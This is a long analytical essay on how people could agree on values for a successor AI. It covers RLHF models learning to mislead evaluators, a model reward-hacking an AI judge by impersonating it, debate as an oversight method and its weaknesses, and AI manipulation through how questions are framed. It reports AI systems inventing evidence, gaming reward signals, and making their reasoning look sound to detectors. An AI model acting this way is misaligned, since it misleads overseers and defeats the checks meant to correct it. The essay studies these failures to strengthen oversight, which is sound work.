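Combining many people's judgments creates a further problem if they disagree. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) thinks language models could help people carry out wide reflective equilibrium by comparing principles and finding counterexamples. He also warns that a model may produce a polished reconciliation when people still disagree. Their judgments may fall into several clusters based on incompatible values, and a single moderate answer hides this.

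Suppose five of nine principals think a hospital may never sacrifice a patient to benefit AI copies, and the other four think it may if the benefit is large enough. The AI proposes that hospitals "give great weight to every patient while respecting the welfare of all". All nine could sincerely endorse this, and the average rating would be excellent. But they would still disagree about what the hospital may do, and the successor would have to settle that question itself.

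Tessler and colleagues answer a similar worry by saying that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the fair result of a process without fully agreeing with it. This is a good defense when the statement is a starting point for further negotiation among people, but a weaker one when the statement will direct an AI system, because whoever interprets the vague parts then makes the decision.

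Principals could detect this by asking each person to apply the draft to specific cases before seeing anyone else's answers. If all nine endorse the statement about patients, but five say it forbids the sacrifice and four say it permits it, they agree only on the wording. The Habermas Machine has no such step. Values cards are more specific than most group statements, but "Religious Adherence" would probably have failed the same test, since its author and a Muslim reader would have disagreed about whom it covered.

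Another option is to keep the disagreement visible. *Habermolt* describes two alternatives to a single consensus statement. Pol.is, an online platform, groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and shows where the groups differ. Fish and colleagues have a method for selecting several statements that together represent a population's opinions in proportion to how widely they are held. The moral graph does something similar on a small scale, since it makes no recommendation in the roughly 4 percent of conflicts that its participants could not resolve. Principals who received several drafts, each with an account of who supports it and why, would still have to choose or compromise, but they would know what they were giving up.

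They would also need to protect anyone who notices a problem the others have missed. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups an AI posted arguments against the emerging majority view, and in others it relayed the junior member's messages. Across all groups, including those without AI support, 80 percent of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. The seniors discounted messages they thought an AI had written, and the juniors whose views it had relayed felt ignored. If one of nine principals realizes that a draft was engineered, a secret vote before the discussion would at least put her objection on record. Requiring a written answer to any serious objection would make it harder for the other eight to ignore hers.

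## Models trained to win approval, and debate as a remedy

The Habermas Machine writes many statements and picks one that it predicts people will like. Developers build a similar selection into language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers score highly. If the principals' AI has been trained this way, its drafts may be shaped to win approval even though nobody intended that.

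Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

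The evaluators, who were paid more for correct verdicts, judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from a model before or after the training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of reward. One imitated people's ratings of similar answers, and the other imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This measure agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

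| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers barely became more correct. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. If they accepted 80 percent of correct answers both before and after the training, then by the pass-rate formula, their acceptance would have raised confidence in an answer from 50 to 66 percent before the training, but only to 55 percent after it.

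The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazy. The model's arguments had become harder to fault. The untrained model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or ended up defending the other answer, while the trained one invented plausible statistics, quoted the passage selectively and stayed consistent. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of approval, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward, not the training method itself.

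These were small models, now years out of date, and the evaluators had only minutes. Principals with months to spend would surely catch more errors, but they would also face a far more capable AI.

### Newer models and an AI judge

Developers now often replace the human raters with another AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems and used the smaller Flash Lite to judge whether each solution was correct. They left the true answers out of training and used them only to measure accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 73 percent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising.

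The model had found non-mathematical ways to influence the judge: declaring problems flawed, adopting an authoritative tone, and inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions impersonated the judge in this way. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. People would notice a solution that impersonates them, so we can't infer from this how often a newer model would fool human evaluators. But this more recent model still gave up accuracy when it was under enough pressure to win approval.

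*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) discusses a more familiar example. An answer can look well sourced when it isn't, and the only way to tell is to look up the citations, a laborious step that rating systems tend to omit. The principals cannot check an AI's moral claims by looking them up.

### Why selecting for approval weakens approval

A small model shows what goes wrong. Suppose the principals' approval of a draft is the sum of its quality and its appeal, where appeal covers everything that makes a draft attractive without making it better. If the two are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, then:

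expected quality = approval × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of appeal)

If drafts differ as much in appeal as in quality, half of a high approval score reflects quality. If appeal varies three times as widely as quality, its variance is nine times as large, and only a tenth of the score reflects quality. An AI that gets better at varying its style and arguments could therefore make approval less informative about quality without writing worse drafts.

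In this model, choosing the most popular draft still helps a little, since higher approval always means somewhat higher expected quality. It stops helping when extreme appeal is easier to produce than extreme quality, or when producing it reduces quality. Kenton and colleagues' model seems to have reached that point when its accuracy peaked and began to fall.

In the "siren worlds" thought experiment, a malicious AI can only design future worlds and show them to people, who may then choose to bring one about. It would design a world that looked wonderful wherever people were likely to inspect it, and hide the suffering elsewhere. It would have plenty of room to do this because a world is vastly more complicated than any inspection of it. A set of values leaves similar room to hide bad results when the principals have checked thirty cases and a successor will apply the values to millions.

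If such worlds are possible, even a program with no intention of deceiving anyone could find them by ranking all possible worlds on how well they pass inspection. There are also "marketing worlds", which hide nothing but in which everything serves to impress the inspector. Happy people don't spend their days proving their happiness to an observer, so someone who controlled a population of lifelike puppets could make the puppets outscore them on any test of happiness that an observer could apply from outside.

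Good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, because a siren world needs extra machinery to conceal what is wrong with it. That would be reassuring if people chose at random among the worlds that passed, but it helps much less if they choose the one that scores highest.

### A search over fifty drafts

The search can mislead the principals without covering all possible worlds. Suppose each wrong draft independently has a 5 percent chance of passing their check. The chance that at least one of n wrong drafts passes is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 percent for ten drafts and 92 percent for 50. An AI that can predict the principals' verdicts could run this search privately and submit only a draft it expects to pass. The principals would see one draft pass a check that only 5 percent of wrong drafts pass, and would trust it far more than they should.

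Fifty drafts from one AI will not be independent. If they all shared the same strengths and flaws, they would pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one passes would stay at 5 percent. An AI that learned from each failure could raise that chance above 92 percent. Either way, the principals need to know how many drafts the AI tried, including those it tested only against its own predictions.

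The principals can also reduce the danger by accepting the first draft that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose one draft in ten is correct, and 90 percent of those pass the principals' review. One in a thousand is wrong but so attractive that they would prefer it to any other. The rest are ordinary mistakes, of which 5 percent pass. If the principals read drafts in random order and accept the first that passes, it has a 66 percent chance of being correct and less than a 1 percent chance of being one of the attractive wrong drafts. If they read a thousand drafts and choose their favorite, the chance that it is one of the attractive wrong drafts is 63 percent.

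The protection comes from the random order. If the AI decides which draft to show first, or was trained to write drafts people approve of, most of the search has happened before the principals start reading. Raising the standard for "good enough" too far also brings the problem back, because only irresistible drafts can meet it.

### Philosophers as graders

Developers who want an AI to be better at moral philosophy could have it write arguments, ask professional philosophers to grade them, and train it on the grades. But this rewards the arguments that philosophers find convincing, which may not be the correct ones. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order of cases influenced philosophers' judgments as much as everyone else's, so training on philosophers' grades could reward an AI for presenting cases in a persuasive order. The AI might end up sincerely recommending a mistaken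 theory that very few people could resist.

One suggested fix is to add questions with provable answers to the training and penalize the AI whenever it persuades the graders of something false. The AI might then learn a general habit of being persuasive only when it is right, and keep that habit on moral questions. Language models trained to behave badly in one narrow area have begun to behave badly in others, so good behavior might spread too. Wen and colleagues' models trained on correctness misled people less, but only on the kind of task they were trained for.

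The weak point is the step from provable questions to moral ones. The AI could learn to be careful only when a question looks checkable. Philosophical arguments can also mislead people in their own ways, such as by shifting the meaning of "person" halfway through or debunking only inconvenient judgments, and an AI would have little chance to unlearn these habits while doing mathematics.

Wen and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity. On a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty programs, it scored 99.3 percent, on a scale where guessing scores 50. On the faulty programs from their own approval-trained model, it did little better than guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that such a result may mean only that the detector failed to carry over from one task to another, and that the model may still contain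 some other sign of the fault. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a safeguard that works on planted errors will work on errors that training produced by accident.

The provable questions may be more useful for measurement than for training. If an AI can persuade the philosophers to accept 40 percent of a set of false claims about logic or probability, they know roughly how far to trust their agreement with it about ethics. As with planted statements, the true figure for ethics could be higher.

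### Judgments the AI has not seen

Engineers who train a model usually set aside some of the data and test the model on it afterwards. A model that has only memorized its examples will do well on those and badly on the data held back. Principals can likewise give the AI some of their considered judgments to work from and test its draft on the rest.

Suppose they have 60 judgments on yes-or-no cases, show the AI 30, and accept a draft if it disagrees with at most two of the other 30. The table uses invented but plausible figures and treats the cases as independent.

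| Draft | Agreement with each withheld judgment | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the 30 judgments shown | 70% | 0.2% |
| Correct, where the principals are right in 95% of cases | 95% | 81% |
| Written by an AI that predicts the withheld judgments | 97% | 94% |

The test is very good at catching drafts that the AI has fitted too closely to the judgments it saw. Without the withheld judgments, such a draft would pass every time. But an AI that can predict the principals' judgments gains nothing from seeing them. Its draft passes more often than the correct one, so a pass would be slight evidence against a draft, as it was in the narrow test.

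In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the evaluators' own tests served as withheld judgments because the model never saw them in training. The trained model's wrong programs could still pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set of tests for that problem. The evaluators tended to write a few short tests with simple numbers, and rewarding the model for passing simple tests was enough to produce wrong programs that could pass them.

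Withheld judgments should therefore be hard to predict as well as secret. Before the test, the principals could ask a separate AI to guess them, and keep only those it got wrong. But a judgment may be hard to predict because the person made it carelessly or would answer differently next week. Before using these judgments, the principals would have to check that they still held them months later, and might not have many left.

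The principals should also use each set of withheld judgments only once. A draft fitted to the 30 judgments shown has a 0.2 percent chance of passing, but if the AI may submit 50 such drafts against the same set, the chance that at least one passes is about 10 percent, even if the AI learns nothing from the rejections. If the principals explain their rejections, they will soon reveal the withheld judgments to the AI.

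### Adding an opponent

Principals who have trouble finding the flaws in a draft could have a second AI look for them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method of this kind, called debate. Two AI systems of equal ability, often copies of the same model, argue for opposing answers over a few rounds. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI, then picks a winner, and in training the winner gets the reward. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge only has to recognize a flaw in an argument once the other side has pointed it out.

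Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. In an early success, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges find the right answer when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so part of the gain came from the debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Principals can already read the whole draft but lack a way to evaluate it.

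More recent experiments have tested debate on people who start out with the wrong view. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy did not help, with accuracy going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, but it also finished higher. In another experiment, combining several judges' votes and weighting some more heavily raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

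A judge who is right 58 percent of the time is still often wrong. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was well within the range of chance. When weaker AI models acted as judges, debate sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Human judges did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reaching 70.1 percent accuracy on claims about COVID-19 with debate.

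Debaters can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as professional-sounding jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong.

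Only 30 percent of participants could say which side had used the trick, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side. The order of speaking mattered even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the tricks might have less effect in a typical debate, though a model trained to win debates would also keep the tricks that worked.

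### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps the judge in a debate. In their version of debate, one AI proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic may agree or disagree with it. A weaker AI then judges whether the solution is right. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

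In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the other two, neither condition held. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are plausible. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so principals might get most of the benefit from a single independent critique.

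Kenton and colleagues tested whether training with a critic prevents the decline they had seen with the judge alone. One model played both roles, and the critic was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer. The model's own accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent, and no longer collapsed afterward. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

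However, the critic needed a length limit. Without one, it won almost every exchange by writing so much that the judge gave in. Kenton and colleagues think that a trained debater will exploit the judge unless someone prevents it. They settled on limits of up to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but they were rewarded for winning and learned to attack every solution instead. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them.

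A critic trained to win is therefore also trained to gain approval. If principals heard a fluent objection to every draft, they would reject some correct drafts and might eventually stop listening to objections.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate also has a theoretical weakness, known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose an AI defends a false conclusion with an argument of 200 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may be able to tell that the conclusion is false but not find the bad step. If the opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, the judge has little reason to believe it, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long and correct argument. Checking ten steps at random would find the mistake only 5 percent of the time.

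In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One side breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, so it can express doubt about a claim without locating the exact error. Elasky and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 theoretical result by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. A more varied jury might reduce that risk.

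The UK AI Security Institute has sketched how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues, debate training helps to produce an honest system. Elasky and colleagues list the assumptions this requires. Debate must supply a reward that the developers can trust, and the problem of obfuscated arguments must have an answer. Training must also try enough different behavior to find better strategies (roughly, the exploration assumption) and then settle on them (roughly, the convergence assumption). Experiments can test whether the reward is accurate for mathematics and code, but nobody can test it in the same way for the values of a successor. Even an honest system could also be mistaken.

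### Debate about moral questions

Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones when a question has no objective answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four language models debate 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Before the debates, they asked each model the questions repeatedly and recorded which side it favored.

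Before some debates, models could choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. They often switched to the judge's likely view, but rarely changed sides without such a description. Principals should therefore assign positions to the debaters and keep them from seeing the sealed record of initial judgments.

The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whoever was arguing for it, so the arguments seem to have had little effect. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly followed its prior beliefs. Some dilemmas may also have had a better side, but without right answers to compare against, the researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

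The models were also more persuasive when they defended the side they had favored beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. Another explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared many of the debaters' opinions and so found arguments for them more convincing. If so, the debates rewarded agreement with a shared bias.

Shared bias limits how many flaws AI critics can find, however many critics there are. If each critic had an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a flaw, ten critics would all miss it only about once in a thousand times. But if 40 percent of flaws come from an assumption that all the critics share, they will all miss those flaws, and even a hundred critics would find no more than 60 percent of the total. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that their training differed. *Scaling Laws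 For Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that advanced debaters might even collaborate to deceive the judge.

Still, the principals can check some of what a critic says about a moral proposal without a record of right answers. A critic might show that the amended draft, which protects patients from sacrifice for the sake of AI systems, still permits sacrificing nurses. The principals could confirm that by reading the draft. The critic might also point out that the AI had debunked their judgment about the patient while leaving alone the judgments in favor of equal welfare, and they could confirm that too. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings likewise verified what they were told. If the critic says instead that sacrificing a nurse is wrong, the principals can check that only against their own judgment, and the debate may just have made them more or less sure of it.

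Debate is therefore better at exposing hidden implications and omissions than at deciding which values are right. It is also more useful if "correct" means that the principals would endorse the proposal without being steered, because an opponent who raises what the AI left out makes one-sided steering harder.

In the hospital case, two AI debaters might argue about how large a benefit to AI copies would justify sacrificing the patient. Both might assume that welfare adds up across identical copies, and the principals could conclude that this was the one point nobody disputed. They would probably need a human critic who had never accepted that assumption to challenge it.

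## Carlsmith's plan for AI philosophy and Wei Dai's objections

Principals who don't trust any available AI on a hard question, such as whether copies count separately, could leave it open until they have a better AI. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith recommends roughly this order, with one important exception. He works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but says he speaks only for himself and that the company's communications staff did not review the essay.

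Carlsmith thinks AIs will need philosophy because they will have to apply human concepts to cases that people have never encountered. Philosophers do something similar when they propose that knowledge is justified true belief and look for justified true beliefs that nobody would call knowledge. They then try to bring the definition and their intuitions into reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith compares the familiar examples to an AI's training data and the unfamiliar ones to situations outside that data.

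Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct way to extend a concept. People who share values might still disagree about using pigs in medical experiments because they refine those values differently. We may want an AI to refine values our way simply because it is ours. So Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection, and leaves open whether it is also objectively correct. This is close to the endorsement standard for a correct proposal, and both face the problem that different people may reflect differently. Carlsmith does not try to settle this problem, which he compares to the question of whose values an AI should follow.

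### Capability and disposition

Carlsmith says an AI needs both the capability to do human-like philosophy and the disposition to do that kind rather than some other. He expects capability to arrive eventually as AIs become more intelligent, though perhaps later than people need it. A superintelligent AI would know better than we do how we would extend our idea of manipulation to a new case. The worry is that it might not act on that knowledge.

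Making an AI more capable without giving it the right disposition makes its principals' position worse. An AI that can predict what they would endorse after years of reflection can probably also predict what they will endorse now, and could write its draft to get their immediate approval.

Carlsmith thinks disposition may be especially hard to secure in philosophy. Researchers can grade forecasters on questions that resolve soon, and they can check safety arguments on low-stakes systems first. Ethics provides no such feedback. We can observe which moral views people come to agree on, but those views could still be wrong. He also suggests that any intelligent species might arrive at similar ways of judging whether a technology is safe, while our ethics may depend on peculiarities of human psychology. If so, an AI could learn to reason well about everything else without learning to reason about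 ethics as we do.

An AI that starts with good values can also reason its way out of them. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI committed to honesty that reflects further, decides that something else outweighs honesty, and starts deceiving people.

### Which questions can wait

Carlsmith thinks people don't need to solve ethics, or even settle on a procedure for solving it, before they build advanced AI. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and do not go rogue, for example by lying about their motives, copying themselves to outside computers or killing people. Seeing that such behavior is unacceptable doesn't require subtle philosophy. These AIs could run alignment experiments. More controversially, he thinks they could also do much of the conceptual work, such as building the case that a new kind of system is safe.

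People would then use those AIs to work on the questions that require a closer match to human thinking. The AIs might help people design successors that match more closely, emulate human brains in software, or find ways to leave some questions to ordinary human judgment.

Part of his case for waiting is that we survive most philosophical mistakes. Every day, people misjudge what counts as dishonest without causing a disaster. He adds that borderline cases often matter less, because whatever makes them borderline also removes some of what we value. For example, someone who values life need not care very much whether a self-copying pattern in a simple computer simulation is alive.

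That argument is weaker in the hospital case. Copies of an AI may be borderline cases of beings with welfare, but there could be billions of them, so even a little value in each would add up to a great deal. But if they have none, a successor that counts them would sacrifice the patient for nothing.

Carlsmith also points out that a concept only has to withstand the pressure an AI will actually put on it. An AI that treats honesty as a limit on its behavior is less likely to push the concept to strange extremes than one that tries to be as honest as possible. By the same reasoning, a successor that maximized total welfare would strain the concept of welfare far more than one with a duty to avoid cruelty would.

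Principals who followed this plan could ask an early AI for a short list of limits, keep the power to correct the successor, and postpone equal welfare. They would probably not ask the early AI for a complete set of values. The main risk is that some early decisions may be permanent. Carlsmith mentions space colonization and global governance as areas where wrong answers could get locked in.

### The exception for manipulation

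Carlsmith thinks we can't put off the question of manipulation. He finds it plausible that if AIs systematically manipulated people, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. He also thinks we understand manipulation poorly. Direct brainwashing obviously counts, but it is unclear to what extent emotional rhetoric does.

The other questions can wait because people will have AI help with them later. But the AIs that help may already be able to manipulate the people using them. If those people asked such an AI to help define manipulation, it could manipulate their choice of definition.

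Carlsmith argues that an AI unsure whether some conduct is manipulative may not be able to settle the question by asking. The conduct may be too complicated to explain, for instance if it involves a million different bots and an intricate data structure, or the decision may be too urgent. Explaining the conduct also sometimes raises the same question of manipulation, because the AI can tell that the answer will depend on how it presents the matter.

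### When the presentation decides the answer

Suppose the AI asks the principals whether two identical copies of a program count as one beneficiary or two. It can describe them as two copies, each asking for help (manner X), or as one program stored in two places (manner Y). Both descriptions are accurate, but the AI predicts that the principals will answer "two" if it uses X and "one" if it uses Y.

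The AI has to use some description, so it can't ask without affecting the answer. Letting the principals choose the description doesn't solve this, because the AI would have to explain the choice to them, and its explanation could also determine the answer. If it gives both descriptions together, it still has to choose which comes first.

The AI could toss a coin to decide between X and Y, but it would still have chosen those two descriptions from among many, and the principals' view of copies would depend on the coin. Alternatively, the principals could write the question themselves. This is a good solution when they understand the issue well enough, but Carlsmith thinks they often won't.

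The AI could also tell the principals that they would say "two" if it asked one way and "one" if it asked another. They would learn that they have no settled judgment about copies, which is more useful than either answer. However, an AI could choose to tell them this only when it disliked the answer they were about to give. They should therefore ask for such a forecast on every question, and check some of the forecasts by asking separate groups the two versions of the question.

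In the narrow test, the danger arises when the AI words the cases on which the principals record their initial judgments. The earlier version of the test has 30 cases and allows at most two conflicts. Suppose a draft conflicts with eight judgments when the principals word the cases, but another accurate wording would reverse six of those judgments. An AI that chose the wording could cut the conflicts to two, so the draft would pass, and the sealed record would not show that the wording had changed the result.

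The wide test gives the AI more opportunities, since it can choose a presentation at every stage of the discussion. Twelve questions with two presentations each allow 4,096 routes. If each route had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ending with the principals accepting a particular wrong draft, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one route did. Real routes overlap heavily, so the chance could be much lower. But an AI that could predict where each route led would need only one route that ended in acceptance.

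The dilemma also makes the endorsement standard harder to apply, because that standard relies on unsteered reflection. If every way of raising a question favors some answer, reflection without outside influence may not exist, and avoiding steering has to mean something weaker. It could mean that the AI may foresee the answer but must not choose the presentation because of it. For example, the AI could use manner X because it is shorter, but not to get the answer "two".

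### Judging the process as well as the output

Both of those AIs would send the principals the same message, so the principals could not tell them apart by reading it. They would need evidence about how the AI chose.

Carlsmith suggests several ways to judge an AI's output. Developers can collect very good examples of human philosophy, and he especially wants examples of people applying a principle to a live case rather than academic papers. They can ask the best human philosophers to evaluate arguments that those philosophers could not have written. They can then use AI to help humans evaluate output, which is known as scalable oversight and includes methods such as debate. He would also train related abilities, such as mathematics, legal analysis, forecasting and sensitivity to literature.

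His other tools concern the process. Transparency research tries to find out what happens inside an AI while it reasons. A "behavioral science of generalization" would study how training in one setting affects behavior in another. For example, researchers could let AIs reflect on their values, and even modify themselves, in a contained environment and observe the results. He would use AI to help with all of this.

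A behavioral experiment could address the presentation dilemma. Researchers would give an AI simulated principals who give answer A when a question is presented in manner X and answer B when it is presented in manner Y, then repeat the run with those reactions reversed. An AI that chose the clearer presentation would use X about equally often in both runs. If it used X 85 percent of the time in the first run and 15 percent in the second, it would be pursuing answer A. The researchers could learn this without knowing whether A was correct. However, an AI that recognized the experiment might behave better than usual.

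Process evidence is valuable because it catches different failures than a review of the draft does. In this table, the figures are invented and the two checks are independent.

| Draft | Passes a review of its content | Process looks sound | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Honest mistake | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Engineered | 99% | 40% | 40% |

If the three kinds of draft are equally common, passing either check alone raises the probability that a draft is correct from 33 to 41 percent, and passing both raises it to 55 percent. The review removes most honest mistakes, which the process check misses because an AI can reason sincerely and still be wrong. The process check removes most engineered drafts.

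This advantage disappears if the AI learns to make its process look sound. If 90 percent of engineered drafts passed the process check, a draft that passed both that check and the review would leave the principals at 41 percent, no better than the review alone. Training an AI to satisfy a transparency tool would encourage it to make its process look sound. The detector's failure in Wen and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a tool that catches planted faults may miss those that arise in training.

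A process check also needs a standard. Researchers can define one fairly easily for bad faith, such as presenting an issue a certain way because of the answer that will produce. A standard for good philosophical reasoning is much harder to define, and some people think nobody yet knows how to do it.

### Dai's case for metaphilosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, believes people need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy to learn the right way to reflect on their values. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. People mostly agree on what counts as good reasoning in mathematics and science, so they have some basis for checking an AI's work in those fields. Philosophers have no comparable agreement to appeal to when they disagree about copies of an AI. Even if a transparency tool revealed every step of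 an AI's moral reasoning, they would still argue about whether the steps were good.

He also worries that human reflection is unsafe when an AI can influence it. People already make mistakes in philosophy, and a clever AI could exploit the weaknesses behind those mistakes. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organization that studies how AI may affect the long-run future, he discussed how worried we should be about superpersuasion and whether AIs' wisdom must lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

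Dai adds that morality is largely a status game. People gain or lose standing by the values they express, and they rarely discuss this because admitting it lowers their standing. If he is right, few moral judgments meet Rawls's condition that the person judging has nothing to gain from the answer. An AI could exploit this by truthfully mentioning that the people whom the principals most admire support equal welfare.

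One remedy Dai has suggested is for AIs to support people's philosophical reasoning and correct its errors, using a true theory of metaphilosophy. Since no such theory exists, he sees the difficulty of philosophy as an added reason to pause AI development. He would want the pause to last until people had made enough progress, presumably for decades. Meanwhile, he wants more philosophers to explain the problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, many of whom don't see them.

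### Replies to Dai

Carlsmith would reply that people have always needed to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path. This reply is persuasive for decision theory or the value of distant futures, which principals can probably leave alone for some time. It is less persuasive for manipulation, where he largely shares Dai's concern. If the next few steps include long conversations with an AI about values, principals need at least part of a theory of good reflection before those conversations begin.

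They may not need all of it. A rough rule, such as one that forbids choosing a presentation because of the answer it will produce, would rule out some steering even if the deeper questions remained open. Carlsmith's point about pressure applies here too, since a rough rule may work for a less capable AI but fail for a more capable one.

Another reply is that no theory of good reasoning would settle anything, because people would judge the theory by whether it preserved their existing beliefs. Changing their minds would then take the kind of persuasion that works equally well for false views. Dai concedes that this could happen. He hopes that a good theory would be attractive enough to win people over anyway, or that its unwelcome implications would emerge only after much more work. Committing to a standard before knowing its implications prevents people from rigging it, but a manipulator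 would also want them to do this, which makes the second hope a little uncomfortable.

Some readers think Dai is treating a decision as if it were a factual question. Principals who hesitate over how to count copies may lack a fact that research could supply, or they may be torn between two ways of counting when no fact settles which is right. The two states feel alike, but research can't resolve the second. Even if these readers are right, the question isn't safe to delegate, because an AI that chose how to count copies would be making the decision for the principals.

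Others expect an aligned AI to be an assistant with no philosophical agenda, which would trace the implications of each view and leave the conclusion to people. That would be a great help, but the assistant would still have to decide which implications to present first. A sociological reply is that nobody would put AIs in charge of philosophy if they were known to be bad at it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. But people can usually recognize bad mathematics more easily than bad philosophy.

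A comment on Dai's post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* objects that the concept of metaphilosophy is "hopelessly broad", since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will reach it. That is a fair complaint about a research program, but for principals the useful part is the narrow question of which ways of changing their minds they should accept from an AI.

### The case that AI can do philosophy

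Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, he gives about 60 percent odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he thinks AIs will probably come closer than humans. He ranks current models above most philosophy undergraduates but below doctoral students.

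He observes that evolution selected people for reproduction, not philosophical insight, yet they seem to know some things that nobody can verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago already looking old. Developers, however, could aim directly at philosophical skill. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so AIs could make progress quickly.

He anticipates the objection that moral facts might just be facts about what we would value under ideal conditions. He says AIs would then find them more easily, because what people would care about in a hypothetical situation is verifiable. The presentation dilemma makes this doubtful. If principals would count copies one way after one fair discussion and another way after a second, the AI could verify both facts and still not know which discussion was ideal.

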